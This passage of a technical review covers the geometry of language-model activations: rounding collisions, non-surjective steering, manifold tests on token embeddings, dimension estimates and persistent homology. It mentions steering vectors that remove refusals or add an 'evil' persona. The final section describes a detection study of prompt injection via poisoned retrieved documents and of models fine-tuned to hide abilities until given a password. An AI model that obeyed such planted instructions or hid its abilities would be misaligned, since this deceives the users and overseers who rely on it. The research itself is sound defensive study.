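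This is consistent with the tests, which sampled a tiny number of prompts, mostly much shorter ones. But it means that the last activation is not strictly injective for some models as people run them. This counting argument does not apply to SipIt, because the number of vectors it uses grows with the length of the prompt.

von Strauss derives how coarse the rounding can be before it merges activations in a given set. If the closest two are a distance m apart, they remain distinct as long as each moves by less than m/2. Rounding each of d components to a grid with step δ moves a vector by at most √d · δ/2, so the activations stay distinct whenever

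δ < m/√d.

In a test of 100,000 texts from film reviews and web pages, no two produced the same activations at 16 bits, or after the activations were rounded to 8 bits. At 4 bits, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in deep layers. The rounding was crude because it used one grid per layer, wide enough for the largest component, so a single outlier made the steps coarser for all the others.

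Nikolaou and colleagues also found no collisions in 4-bit models, but they rounded the weights. This produces a slightly different model whose activations can still take many values. Rounding the activations merges nearby vectors directly.

### Activations with no prompt behind them

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, ask whether a prompt could reproduce the effect of activation steering. They write a steered activation as

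r̃ᵢ = F(r̃₍<ᵢ₎, sᵢ; Θ) + λv,

where F computes the activation at position i from the earlier activations and the current token sᵢ, Θ stands for the parameters, v is the steering vector and λ its strength. Prompts are countable, so the activations they produce are countable too, while the space of vectors is continuous. Mishra and colleagues call every point that no prompt produces a "hole".

These are not holes in the topological sense. With a maximum prompt length, the reachable activations are finitely many isolated points, and the "holes" together form one connected region that contains almost the entire space. (Without a maximum length, countability alone wouldn't make the points isolated, since fractions are countable and yet lie arbitrarily close to every number.)

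Mishra and colleagues prove three theorems, all with the technique from the injectivity proof:

- **Random vectors.** If the parameters and v both come from distributions with densities, the probability that a steered activation equals an activation from any prompt is zero.
- **Difference-of-means vectors.** In practice, v is usually the average activation on one set of prompts minus the average on a contrasting set. The probability of a match is again zero, if each set has at least two prompts and some further conditions hold.
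- **Vectors chosen to collide.** One can always pick v as the difference between a reachable activation and the current one, which forces a match at one position. The activations at the next position then almost surely differ.

The result for difference-of-means vectors needs its own proof because v depends on the same parameters as the activations. If each set contained a single prompt, adding v to one prompt's activation would give exactly the other prompt's activation. The proof excludes such cases by assuming, among other things, that no position holds the same token in all prompts of a set. Chat models usually wrap every prompt in the same formatting tokens, which violates this assumption, although Mishra and colleagues consider it true of all practical sets. A different construction could probably extend the proof to chat prompts.

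These holes exist because tokens are discrete. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, allow arbitrary input vectors and get the opposite answer. They prove that any continuous function f becomes surjective when it reads a normalized input and adds its output to the residual stream, as attention and MLP steps do in GPT-style models:

g(x) = x + f(LN(x)).

When the layer normalization includes the constant ε, a short argument shows that x + f(LN(x)) can equal any target vector y. Since the inputs to f have limited length, its output is never longer than some C. The map x ↦ y − f(LN(x)) therefore sends the ball of radius C around y into itself, and by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some point x unchanged. For that point, x + f(LN(x)) = y. The same argument works for a whole sequence of vectors, and for one layer after another.

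Every steered activation can therefore be produced by some sequence of input vectors, though these generally aren't the embeddings of any tokens. The theorem gives no method for finding them. Mishra and colleagues placed up to 15 optimized vectors before a prompt and could not reproduce the steered answers. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem lets every input vector vary, including those of the prompt itself. Their own claim excludes such soft prompts.

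### Trying to invert steered activations

Mishra and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Gemma 3 1B. They either subtracted a refusal vector, to make the model stop declining requests, or added a persona vector, to make it answer like an "evil" character. For each vector, they ran ten prompts with and without steering and recorded the activations at the layer where the vector is applied.

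SipIt recovered the original prompts from the unsteered activations. From the steered activations, it failed at the first token for every model and every prompt. A token counted as a match if its distance was about ten times smaller than that of the next-best token. Exact equality was not required because running many inputs in one batch causes small numerical differences.

The failure at the first token means that no prompt of any length reproduces the steered activations position by position, because the activation at position 1 depends only on that token and SipIt can check every possible token. However, a prompt with extra text at the start might produce them at later positions, and a search that assumes a fixed length would miss such a prompt.

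Although no token matched exactly, Mishra and colleagues then took the nearest one at each position. These tokens usually spelled the original prompt and otherwise differed from it only slightly. They stayed close to it even at high steering strengths. The models answered the reconstructed prompts as they would without steering. Mishra and colleagues interpret this as a sign that steering causes unnatural shifts that no other prompt can reproduce.

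There is a simpler explanation. Suppose v enters at one layer only, so that the steered activation there is r + λv, where r is the original activation. Let r′ be the activation that a different token would give. The squared distance from r + λv to r is λ²‖v‖², and the squared distance to r′ is

λ²‖v‖² + 2λ v·(r − r′) + ‖r − r′‖².

The original token stays nearest as long as the sum of the last two terms is positive. If v is nearly perpendicular to the differences between candidate tokens, this holds even for a large λ. The reconstruction may therefore show only that a refusal or persona vector has little to do with which token is at a position. That could be true whether or not the steered activation is unusual.

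To test longer prompts, Mishra and colleagues put up to 64 examples before the test query, each pairing a query with the steered model's answer. They compared the activations on the test query and its answer with the steered ones. In Llama 3.2 1B, the distance was smallest with no examples and increased as they added more, even when the examples changed the model's answers in the same direction as steering had. In the other models, the distance increased only slightly. This rules out one plausible kind of prompt, but it's weak evidence about prompts in general because a long prefix changes activations for many reasons.

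### An exact miss can still be a near miss

The reachable activations form a finite set, so almost every vector lies outside it. Adding a millionth to one component of a natural activation almost surely makes it unreachable too, although the model would hardly respond to the change. The theorems therefore don't distinguish steering from a small numerical error. In practice, the distance to the nearest reachable activation is what matters, and Mishra and colleagues leave that to future work.

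The number of possible prompts doesn't determine how far an activation can be from the nearest one a prompt produces. GPT-2's 10⁴⁸¹⁴ possible prompts would be enough to fill a grid with nearly two million points along each of 768 axes. If their activations were spread that evenly, the gaps between them would be tiny. They are surely not spread evenly, but the size of the gaps depends on where training has put the activations.

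The gaps also depend on position. A model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens can reach at most 128,000 activations per layer at position 1, but up to 128,000^1,000 at position 1,000. At each later position, SipIt's test still compares only one candidate per vocabulary token, because it keeps the prefix fixed. The experiments found large distances to these candidates, but a very different prompt might produce a closer activation.

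Rounding further weakens the theoretical argument, which relies on prompts being countable and the vector space being continuous. A 16-bit model can store only finitely many vectors, and long prompts can outnumber them. Some vectors may still be unreachable, but showing this would require evidence from the trained weights. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't cover quantization. They repeated the experiments on a 4-bit version of Llama 3.2 1B and again found no match, so the gap they measured was too large for that amount of rounding to close.

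In models like GPT-2, a long enough steering vector always produces an activation that no prompt can, at any numerical precision. Normalization limits what each block can add, so all reachable activations at a layer lie within some distance B of the origin. Adding a steering vector of length α to one of them gives an activation at least α − 2B away from all of them. However, B is a worst-case bound and is probably much larger than the length of the steering vectors people use.

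A prompt may be able to produce the same text as a steered activation even when it cannot produce the activation itself. Mishra and colleagues put a steered answer in Llama 3.2 1B's prompt and asked the model to copy it. The model copied the answer word for word, but its activations differed from the steered ones. These results support the warning that success with steering does not show that a prompt could do the same, but they do not show that no prompt could.

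### Reachable and natural activations

Activations from gibberish prompts are reachable too. Gibberish prompts vastly outnumber sensible ones, so almost all reachable activations come from gibberish, and some may lie far from any activation that ordinary text produces.

Conversely, an unreachable activation can be close to natural ones, as the example with a millionth shows. Whether steered or patched activations are statistically unusual is therefore a separate question, and answering it requires comparing them with a sample of natural activations.

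A prompt may be able to produce a particular vector but not the whole set of activations in a layer that contains it. This can happen in activation patching, which copies a vector from one run into another. Some prompt can produce the copied vector, since it came from a real run. But in the idealized theory, only one sequence of tokens up to the vector's position can produce it. If the vector goes into the same position in the new run, a single prompt can produce all the layer's activations up to that position only if the two runs' prompts have the same earlier tokens.

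## The shape of the token embedding table

Ordinary text enters a model only as vectors from a fixed list. GPT-2 has 50,257 token embeddings, so a researcher can measure all of them instead of a sample. The natural points in this section are these embeddings before the model adds position vectors or runs any layer.

### Lengths, a shared mean and two shells

GPT-J, a model that the research group EleutherAI released in 2021, has 4,096-dimensional embeddings. Its token embeddings have been described as lying in the overlap of two spherical shells, one centred on the origin and the other on the mean of all the embeddings. Almost any cloud of points in so many dimensions has this arrangement if its mean is not zero.

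To see why, write an embedding as v = μ + δ, where μ is the mean embedding and δ is the token's own deviation from it. Then

‖v‖² = ‖μ‖² + 2μ·δ + ‖δ‖².

If the token embeddings' deviations from their mean μ resemble random Gaussian vectors, the deviations are almost equal in length, with a standard deviation of about 1.1 per cent of the average length in 4,096 dimensions. The embeddings therefore lie in a thin shell around μ. The deviations are also nearly perpendicular to μ, so the cross term in ‖v‖² is small for each embedding v. This makes ‖v‖ nearly constant, so the embeddings also lie in a thin shell around the origin.

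Suppose μ and the deviations all have length 1. Every embedding then has a length of about 1.41, and any two embeddings are about 60 degrees apart instead of 90, because they share the direction of μ. Two tokens are also about 1.41 apart, while each is only 1 away from the mean. So the mean is closer to every token than the tokens usually are to each other, although no token lies near it.

The shells themselves are therefore weak evidence about language. Their thickness could be more informative, because it depends on the effective number of independent components in the deviations. With only 200, for example, the 1.1 per cent would become 5 per cent. A token far outside the shells needs another explanation, such as that training barely updated it.

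### Clusters of similar tokens

Clusters are better evidence that training has organized the table, because independent Gaussian deviations wouldn't produce them. *Analyzing Large Language Model Behavior via Embedding Analysis* (Dey, Robinson and colleagues, 2024) maps GPT-2's embeddings in two dimensions by keeping the 50 directions of greatest variation and then applying t-SNE, a method designed to keep near neighbours together. Most tokens formed one large cluster with no visible structure, but some kinds of token were separate. The vast majority of the 1,694 numeric tokens, such as "354", lay in a group of small clusters to one side. In Llemma-7B, a model for mathematics, capitalized tokens, special symbols and non-English characters formed clusters, but the 44 numeric tokens did not.

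Maps like these can exaggerate gaps, so they are not enough to show that the clusters exist in the full space. But Dey and colleagues also estimated the dimension around each token from the original 768-dimensional vectors. In GPT-2, the median estimate was 15.8 for numeric tokens and 498 for the others, which supports the idea that numbers occupy a different kind of region.

They argue that GPT-2 is poor at mathematics because its numeric tokens lie so close together that the model tends to treat them as interchangeable. When they gave GPT-2 and Llemma-7B over 160,000 mathematical queries, Llemma-7B answered five times as many correctly. But Llemma-7B has more than 50 times as many parameters as this version of GPT-2, and its developers optimized it for mathematics, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the embeddings.

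### Dimension from neighbour counts

The dimension estimates come from counting neighbours. If points are spread evenly over a flat surface, doubling the radius of a ball around one of them multiplies the number of points inside by about four. In a three-dimensional solid, it multiplies the number by eight. For a manifold of dimension n, the count N within a small radius r is about Crⁿ for some constant C, so

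log N = log C + n log r.

A plot of log N against log r is then a straight line with slope n.

Robinson and colleagues turned this into a statistical test of the manifold hypothesis. For each token, they count the number of tokens, k, within each distance of its embedding and plot log k against the log of the distance. On a manifold without edges, the slope should stay the same up to the reach, the scale below which the manifold can't bend back close to itself. The test rejects the manifold hypothesis at a token if the slope changes significantly below that scale, at level 0.001.

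Three GPT-2 tokens illustrate the method. For "#", the line is straight enough for the test to find no irregularity, and its slope gives a dimension of about 53. At that slope, increasing the radius from 3.8 to 4.0 multiplies the number of neighbours by about 15. For "¢", the slope changes at a radius of about 3.9, the kind of change that counts against a manifold. For "$", it changes at 3.8 and again at 4.0. None of these changes is significant at the 0.001 level, so none of the three tokens is an example of a rejection.

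A test may find no change only because it had too few points to detect an irregularity, so such a result does not show that the neighbourhood is a manifold.

### Strips, threads and fibre bundles

Some changes of slope are harmless. For example, a disc centred on the midline of a very long strip of paper 1 cm wide lies entirely on the paper while its radius is below half a centimetre, so the area of paper it covers grows with the square of the radius. A much larger disc sticks out on both sides, and the area it covers grows only in proportion to the radius. The slope of log area against log radius therefore falls from 2 to 1, because the strip looks two-dimensional from close up and one-dimensional from farther away.

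The strip is a simple fibre bundle. Its short cross-sections are the fibres, and its long direction is the base. In data, the fibres might be small variations or noise, while the base contains the larger differences between points. The fibre-bundle hypothesis allows a strip with edges, but requires the fibres to have the same shape everywhere.

Robinson and colleagues prove that, below the reach, the slope in a fibre bundle can fall as the radius grows but can't rise. A significant rise therefore also rejects the fibre-bundle hypothesis. A thread attached to a sheet of paper would produce such a rise. A small ball around a point on the thread contains only thread, so the slope is 1, but a larger ball reaches the sheet and the slope increases. The change at 4.0 for "$" is a rise of this kind.

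### How many tokens the tests rejected

They applied the tests to GPT-2, Llemma-7B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. They ran the fibre-bundle test separately at smaller and larger radii, and the last column gives the median dimension at each.

| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejected | Fibre bundle rejected (smaller / larger radii) | Median dimension (smaller / larger radii) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 / 7 | 389 / 14 |
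| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 / 1 | 4,096 / 11 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 / 2 | 48 / 6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 / 0 | 108 / 5 |

The manifold test rejected the manifold hypothesis for about one token in a thousand in each model. A test at level 0.001 rejects a true hypothesis at the same rate by chance, which would give about 50 rejections each in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B and 32 in each of the other two models. Robinson and colleagues state that the smallest p-values they report account for multiple testing. Chance could explain most of the rejections if this correction covers only the several tests at each token, but almost none if it covers all tokens in a model.

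The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so an overall level of 0.05 requires a p-value below about 10⁻⁶ for GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B, and below 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ for the others. The smallest p-value for the manifold hypothesis is below this threshold in every model, ranging from about 5 × 10⁻⁹ to 3 × 10⁻⁷. For the fibre-bundle hypothesis, only the GPT-2 token "Xan" has a p-value below the threshold. If the individual p-values are sound, the evidence against a smooth manifold therefore holds in all four models, but the full lists of irregular tokens may contain many false positives.

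This makes patterns in the lists hard to interpret. Robinson and colleagues say that GPT-2's irregular tokens, such as "laughable" and "nuance", can appear only at the beginning of words, but a third of the entries in their list aren't labelled this way. They describe Pythia-6.9B's irregular tokens as nearly all fragments or short meaningless strings, but that list includes "Hebrew", "Austria" and "chairman". Showing that any kind of token is especially irregular would require comparing its share of the list with its share of the vocabulary.

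The lists also differ between Llemma-7B and Mistral-7B, which the paper describes as having identical token sets. The paper attributes this to training, which may shape each table differently. But the lists would also differ if they consisted largely of chance rejections.

### What else can change the slope

A vocabulary is finite, so this test, like that of Fefferman and colleagues, can only reject manifolds whose reach is above some limit. A rejection means the neighbourhood either has a singularity (a point where no smooth surface fits) or curves more than the limit allows. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge this and set the limit by inspecting the curves for a random sample of tokens. Their first test also assumes a manifold without edges, so an ordinary edge near a token could cause a rejection.

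There are also very few neighbours from which to estimate such high dimensions. With a slope of 53, a ball that contains 10 tokens would contain GPT-2's whole vocabulary if its radius were only 17 per cent larger. With GPT-2's median slope of 389, 2 per cent would be enough. The formula N ≈ Crⁿ holds in the limit of small radii, but there are no tokens at small radii. The curves for the three example tokens cover radii of around 3.6 to 4.0, so they describe how many tokens lie at almost the same distance more than what happens close to each one.

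Uneven density has a similar effect. A cloud of 50,257 random points from a standard Gaussian in 768 dimensions has no edge, no singularity and the same dimension everywhere. But for a typical point, the calculated slope averages about 150 between the 10th and 100th neighbours, 120 between the 100th and 1,000th, and 85 between the 1,000th and 10,000th. The slopes are far below 768 and keep falling because distances are concentrated around a typical value. GPT-2's embeddings are not such a cloud, and their median slope at small radii is higher, but the example still shows that a slope need not equal a dimension and can fall without any irregularity. The test rejects few tokens, so most gradual changes don't seem to cause rejections, but that doesn't make the slopes reliable measures of dimension.

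The estimated dimension for Llemma-7B depends heavily on the method. Dey and colleagues fitted a single line for each token and got a median dimension of 10.5 for the non-numeric tokens. Robinson and colleagues fitted separate lines for smaller and larger radii and got 4,096 and 11, respectively. The smaller-radius estimate equals the number of components in an embedding, and its lower and upper quartiles are also 4,096, so it looks more like the procedure's upper limit than a measurement.

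Differences in estimated dimension between groups of tokens in one model are probably more trustworthy than the estimates themselves. In GPT-2, the distribution of estimated dimensions has at least three peaks. In a poster, Robinson and colleagues associate one peak with numbers, months, days of the week and compass directions, another with single English words, and a third mostly with word fragments. A connected smooth manifold has the same dimension everywhere, so if these groups really differed this much, the embeddings could not lie on one, even if no individual token had a singularity.

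### Words with several meanings

Singularities might come from language itself. *Topology of Word Embeddings* (Jakubowski, Gašić and Zibrowius, 2020) uses the example of "mole", whose vector should be close to those of "birthmark" and "counterspy", although these two should not be close to each other. If all possible meanings form a smooth manifold, giving several meanings a single vector glues distant points of that manifold together. The result is a pinched manifold, which looks like two sheets of paper touching at one point. No small region around that point resembles a single flat sheet, so the glued space isn't a manifold there.

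Removing the contact point splits its surroundings into two pieces. Jakubowski and colleagues use this to estimate how many meanings a word has. They take the word's 50 nearest neighbours, leave out the word itself, and keep only the direction from the word to each neighbour. They apply persistent homology, which records the scales at which separate groups of directions merge, and add up these scales. A word with neighbours in several distinct directions should get a high score.

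They trained word vectors with fastText, a program that gives each word one fixed vector. For 100 words whose senses human annotators had distinguished, the score's correlation with the number of senses was 0.42. For 62,049 words with sense counts from the dictionary database WordNet, it was only 0.085, or less than 1 per cent of the variance. They point out that WordNet makes much finer distinctions and that their training text was too small to give good vectors for most words. The score did not correlate with word frequency, so frequency does not explain its relation to the number of senses.

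The correlation also depended on the size of the neighbourhood. On the 100 words, it was zero with 10 neighbours and 0.33 with 100, and 50 was the best of the five sizes reported. The score adds up all merging scales, including those within a group, so it can be high even when the neighbours are spread evenly in many directions without forming separate groups.

The evidence that words with several meanings create pinch points is thus suggestive at best, and it comes from word vectors rather than a language model's embedding table. Both give each word or token the same vector in every context. But a language model can separate the meanings of "mole" in later layers, so its embedding table may not need to represent them as fully.

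Robinson and colleagues use the idea to interpret their results. Several tokens that fail the fibre-bundle test have more than one role. For example, "affect" and "monitor" can each be a noun or a verb, and the fragment "aunder" can become "launder", which applies to both clothes and money. But many English words would meet such a loose standard, and Robinson and colleagues don't compare the irregular tokens with a control group. They also say that fibre-bundle rejections are more frequent at larger radii, as one would expect from multiple meanings. This is true of Llemma-7B and Mistral-7B, which have four such rejections between them, but GPT-2 has 12 at smaller radii and 7 at larger ones.

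The two studies are also hard to combine because the neighbour-count test would miss a pinch point where two sheets of the same dimension touch at a token. A ball around that token contains twice as many points at every radius as it would with one sheet, so the slope stays the same. The test could detect a pinch point if the sheets had different dimensions, or from a nearby token whose ball reaches the second sheet only at a larger radius.

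### Whether irregularities reach the output

Robinson and colleagues also ask whether later layers smooth out an irregular embedding table. They first show that a longer prompt can't reliably smooth it out. If the space of single tokens is not a manifold, the space of token sequences can be a manifold for at most every other sequence length.

Their main theorem concerns the outputs. Let w be the number of tokens in the model's context window, ℓ the number of components in an embedding, and d the dimension of some smooth manifold that contains the whole token space. Suppose that someone collects m outputs from the model. If

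m > 2wd/ℓ and m ≤ w,

then a generic transformer maps the space of token sequences into the outputs without tearing it or merging any of its points. All its singularities remain. The first condition ensures that the outputs contain more than twice as many numbers as the input space has dimensions, which leaves enough room to avoid overlaps.

For Mistral-7B, with w = 4,096, ℓ = 4,096 and the median dimension of 48 from the smaller radii, the theorem requires 97 outputs, well within the window. Pythia-6.9B requires 217, and GPT-2 would require 1,038, slightly more than its window of 1,024, so GPT-2 fails the condition. With the dimensions from larger radii, all four models meet it. But the manifold in the theorem must contain every token, and half of the tokens have higher estimated dimensions than the median, so the median is a questionable estimate of the manifold's dimension.

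"Generic" means that the result holds for almost all transformers in a mathematical sense, so a particular trained model could be an exception. The theorem also doesn't show that singularities make outputs unstable. The maps it describes are continuous, even at a pinch point, so nearby inputs produce nearby outputs. These maps preserve the shape of the token space but don't limit how much the output can change when the input changes slightly.

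Robinson and colleagues nevertheless predict that when two prompts have the same meaning and only one contains an irregular token, the model's response to that prompt will probably be less stable. They leave experiments on this to future work. In their poster, they also suggest that irregularities may explain glitch tokens, but they did not test this either. An experiment could replace irregular tokens with regular ones of similar meaning and frequency, and measure how much the responses vary with each. Matching the frequency would matter because tokens that are rare in the training data can cause problems for other reasons.

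The four models are also old, with GPT-2 dating from 2019 and the others from 2023. The results may not hold for newer models, since the estimated dimensions and irregular tokens differ so much even among these four. A larger vocabulary would give each token more neighbours, but at a dimension of 53, doubling the number of tokens reduces the typical distance to the nearest one by only about 1.3 per cent.

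## The dimension and topology of the activations that text produces

Nobody has mapped the topology of a language model's natural activations. Researchers can measure the whole embedding table, but every new text adds activations at every layer, so they can only sample those. They have estimated the dimension of these samples, searched them for loops, and traced curves for single concepts such as days and colours. Most of these studies take one activation per text and layer, at the last token, because only that position can draw on the whole text. Unless stated otherwise, the natural points in this section are last-token activations.

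### Dimension from two neighbours

The two-nearest-neighbour estimator (TwoNN) needs only two distances for each point, r₁ to its nearest neighbour and r₂ to its second-nearest. If the surrounding points fill a d-dimensional region evenly, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂ around the point. A ball of half the radius has 1/2ᵈ of the volume, so r₁ is less than half of r₂ with probability 1/2ᵈ. More generally, the ratio μ = r₂/r₁ exceeds any number x above 1 with probability x⁻ᵈ.

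In high dimensions, most of a ball's volume is near its surface, so the two distances are usually almost equal. The median ratio is 1.41 in two dimensions, 1.07 in ten and 1.007 in a hundred. For n points, the most likely dimension is

d = n / (ln μ₁ + ln μ₂ + … + ln μₙ),

which is also the formula in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*. For example, suppose five activations have the ratios 1.02, 1.05, 1.10, 1.15 and 1.20. Their logarithms add up to 0.486, so the estimate is 5/0.486, or about 10.3. The standard error is roughly the estimate divided by √n. That is 45 per cent of the estimate for five points and 1 per cent for 10,000, if the ratios are independent.

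A few points with very large ratios can lower the estimate. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) therefore discards the largest ratios and estimates the dimension from the slope of a line fitted to the rest.

Noise is a bigger problem, because a point's two nearest neighbours may differ from it mainly by noise, which varies in many directions. The generalized ratios estimator (GRIDE) avoids this by comparing the distances to farther neighbours, such as the 32nd and the 64th, but it must then assume an even density over a larger neighbourhood. Researchers usually try several scales and look for a range where the estimate hardly changes.

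### A peak in the middle layers

In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) applied TwoNN to transformers trained on proteins and images. In three protein models of increasing size, the estimated dimension rose to about 20, 25 and 32 in the first third of the network and then dropped to between 5 and 7. In the image models, it peaked at 25 to 32 and then fell to about 22. Each point in this study was an average over all positions in a sequence.

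In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) looked for the same pattern in five language models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters. They drew 50,000 sequences of 20 tokens from each of three text collections and used GRIDE to estimate the dimension of the activations in groups of 10,000 sequences. The estimates were on the order of 10, although the activations have 4,096 coordinates. In four of the models, a peak in dimension began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In the fifth, OPT, the peak lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23.

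The peak seems to depend on both training and meaningful text. Across the published intermediate versions of Pythia, it grew as training went on. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the tokens of the text collections, the estimated dimension stayed low at all layers. Moving away from natural text can therefore reduce the number of dimensions that activations occupy.

Later studies found similar dimensions and similar patterns across layers. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* reports that the dimension rises to a peak in the middle layers of six models. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) estimates that the activations along reasoning trajectories have 20 to 25 dimensions, regardless of subject or model size.

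### How the choice of texts changes the estimate

Activations of texts that end in the same word tend to lie close together. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, show that this can determine what an estimator of intrinsic dimension measures. They built sets of 10,000 passages, varied the number of different final nouns in each set from one to 10,000, and ran the estimator GRIDE on the activations of Qwen3-8B and seven other models.

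Suppose the passages end in 100 nouns, with 100 passages for each. If GRIDE compares the 32nd and 64th neighbours of a passage ending in "river", both will probably end in "river" too, so the estimate describes how the activation for "river" varies with context. Only 99 other passages end in "river", so the 128th and 256th neighbours must end in other nouns, and an estimate from these describes how different nouns are arranged. An estimate from the 64th and 128th mixes the two kinds of variation. In general, the change begins when the number of passages per noun equals the rank k of the farther neighbour, which happens at 10,000/k nouns. Osman and colleagues found that the change began at this point in all eight models.

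The number of different words in a sample, and how often each appears, can change which word class has the higher estimated dimension. In an ordinary sample, nouns had a much higher estimate than prepositions at nearly every layer. The sample contained over 2,600 different nouns but about 43 different prepositions. With k = 128, the estimate for nouns was therefore based on comparisons between different words, while the estimate for prepositions was based largely on comparisons between uses of the same word. When Osman and colleagues gave both classes 25 words with 400 passages each, prepositions had the higher estimate.

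The mid-layer peak remained after these changes, both within single words and across words. A second, sharper peak near the output appeared only in the sets where the estimator switched between the two, and Osman and colleagues consider it an artefact. Differences in vocabulary are also unlikely to explain the result for shuffled text, because shuffling preserves the frequency of each token.

The same study gives a rough picture of the natural region at small scales. In the early and middle layers, almost all of an activation's nearest neighbours came from passages ending in the same noun, up to the number of such passages available. In the sets with many nouns, this share fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 by the final layers, still far above chance. The region looks like a collection of clouds, one for each final word, which partly mix towards the output. Lists of neighbours can't show whether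 the clouds touch or have empty space between them.

### Whether the estimates are dimensions at all

Schulte and Rügamer (2026) argue in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that these estimators do not track the true dimension, even approximately. Most network layers are Lipschitz maps, which stretch distances by at most a fixed factor. Such a map can't expand a line into a sheet, so the true dimension can't rise from one layer to the next. Yet the estimates do rise, in both image classifiers and language models. A consistent bias could not explain this, because the estimates would still fall or stay level whenever the true dimension did.

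The argument works well for image classifiers, where each layer's output depends only on the previous layer's output. It has a gap for last-token activations, because these also depend on earlier positions through attention. In GPT-2, for instance, all texts of the same length that end in "the" start with the same vector at the last position, and attention then makes these vectors different. The theorem limits the dimension of the activations at all positions together, so the dimension at the last position alone could rise from one layer to the next without contradicting it.

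Schulte and Rügamer also raise an objection that doesn't have this gap. Finitely many token sequences produce only finitely many activations, so the true dimension is zero and any positive estimate depends on the chosen scale.

They also examined what affects the estimates, using 10,000 Wikipedia prompts and three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In the early layers, the distances to near and farther neighbours grew by similar amounts, which brings their ratios closer to 1 and raises the estimated dimension. For example, if the two distances were 1 and 1.2 for every point, the estimate would be about 5.5. Adding 5 to both distances would give 6 and 6.2, and the estimate would rise to about 30.

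The estimates rose and fell with an entropy measure that is high when activations vary about equally in many directions. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that the mid-layer peak reflects a change in how variation is spread across directions. On this reading, the low estimates still show that activations are far from filling their space evenly, but they do not establish a manifold with ten or twenty dimensions.

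### Paths through the layers

Researchers can also count the directions a model needs to make its predictions. In *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2025) cut Thoreau's *Walden* into 50-token passages and followed the last-token activation of each through the 24 layers of GPT-2 medium, using 3,000 to 14,000 passages at a time. The paths clustered around a common course instead of spreading through the whole space.

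At each layer, Sarfati and colleagues ranked perpendicular directions by how much the activations varied along them. They then ran the model again, keeping only the top-ranked directions after every layer. When they kept 256 of the 1,024 directions, the KL divergence from the original predictions was about 10 per cent of the typical divergence between unrelated passages. The important directions turn gradually from layer to layer, so the activations' paths through the layers don't fit into one flat 256-dimensional subspace. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the paths lie near a curved manifold of about 256 dimensions.

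This is compatible with the much lower TwoNN and GRIDE estimates, because a curved set can have fewer dimensions than the flat subspace needed to contain it. Sarfati and colleagues describe curvature between layers. Their test at each layer used a flat subspace, so it does not show whether the activations within a layer lie on a curved set.

Sarfati and colleagues also fed GPT-2 sequences of random tokens. These paths followed a similar course to the *Walden* paths, but a linear classifier could tell the two groups apart at every layer. They describe the groups as lying on "two distinct, yet adjacent, manifolds". This is one of the few direct comparisons between the natural region and its surroundings, but tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary are mostly rarer than those in a book, so the classifier may have partly relied on the final token. Shuffled text would have been a better control.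 A plane that separates two samples also doesn't show that there is a gap between the regions they came from.

In a GPT-2 with random weights, the *Walden* paths were straight and nearly parallel, so the way activations move through the layers of the trained model comes from training. Four Llama and Mistral models showed the same kind of movement as the trained GPT-2, though three of them differed at the last layer.

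### Births and deaths on a circle of six points

None of these measurements can detect a hole, but persistent homology can. To compute it, software usually represents the growing balls around the points by a Vietoris–Rips complex. When the balls have radius ε/2, the complex has an edge between any two points at a distance of at most ε, since their balls touch or overlap. It includes a filled triangle whenever all three edges are present, a solid tetrahedron whenever all six are present, and so on in higher dimensions.

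At ε = 0 there are six separate pieces. Neighbouring points are 1 apart, so at ε = 1 all six edges of the hexagon appear at once, the pieces merge into one, and a loop is born. Points two steps apart are at a distance of 1.73. When ε reaches this value, triangles fill in the loop and it dies. A barcode represents each feature by a bar from its birth to its death:

| Feature | Degree | Birth | Death |
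|---|---|---|---|
| One piece | 0 | 0 | never |
| Five other pieces | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One loop | 1 | 1 | 1.73 |
| One cavity | 2 | 1.73 | 2 |

Between ε = 1.73 and ε = 2, every pair of points is joined except the three opposite pairs, and the filled triangles form the surface of a hollow octahedron. The cavity inside it is an artefact, because the points came from a circle, which has no cavity. Even a correctly computed bar therefore need not correspond to a hole in the region the points came from.

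Barcodes are stable when every point moves a little, but a single extra point can change them substantially. If six points form a regular hexagon with sides of length 1, a seventh point at the centre is at a distance of 1 from all the others. At ε = 1, the hexagon's edges form a loop, but the triangles joining those edges to the centre fill it at the same time, so the loop never appears in the barcode. A hole in a sample of activations may therefore contain natural activations that the sample missed.

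### Barcodes of real activations

Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025), in *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, used persistent homology to compare the activations that normal and adversarial inputs produce in six models: Phi-3-mini, Phi-3-medium, Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B, and Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Each input combined a user's request with a retrieved document. In the adversarial ("poisoned") inputs, the document contained a hidden instruction meant to divert the model. For each layer and condition, they drew 64 random subsamples, each with 4,096 last-token activations, and computed barcodes in degrees 0 and 1, which describe connected pieces and loops but not cavities.

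The poisoned activations were more spread out, so their pieces merged at larger distances. They also had fewer loops, which appeared at larger distances and persisted over a wider range of distances. Fay and colleagues call this "topological compression". It held in most cases, but the number of loops showed no consistent pattern across layers in Llama 3 70B, and part of the effect reversed at layer 32 in Phi-3-mini and Mixtral. Fay and colleagues also report similar compression in two models they had fine-tuned to hide their abilities until a prompt contained a password.

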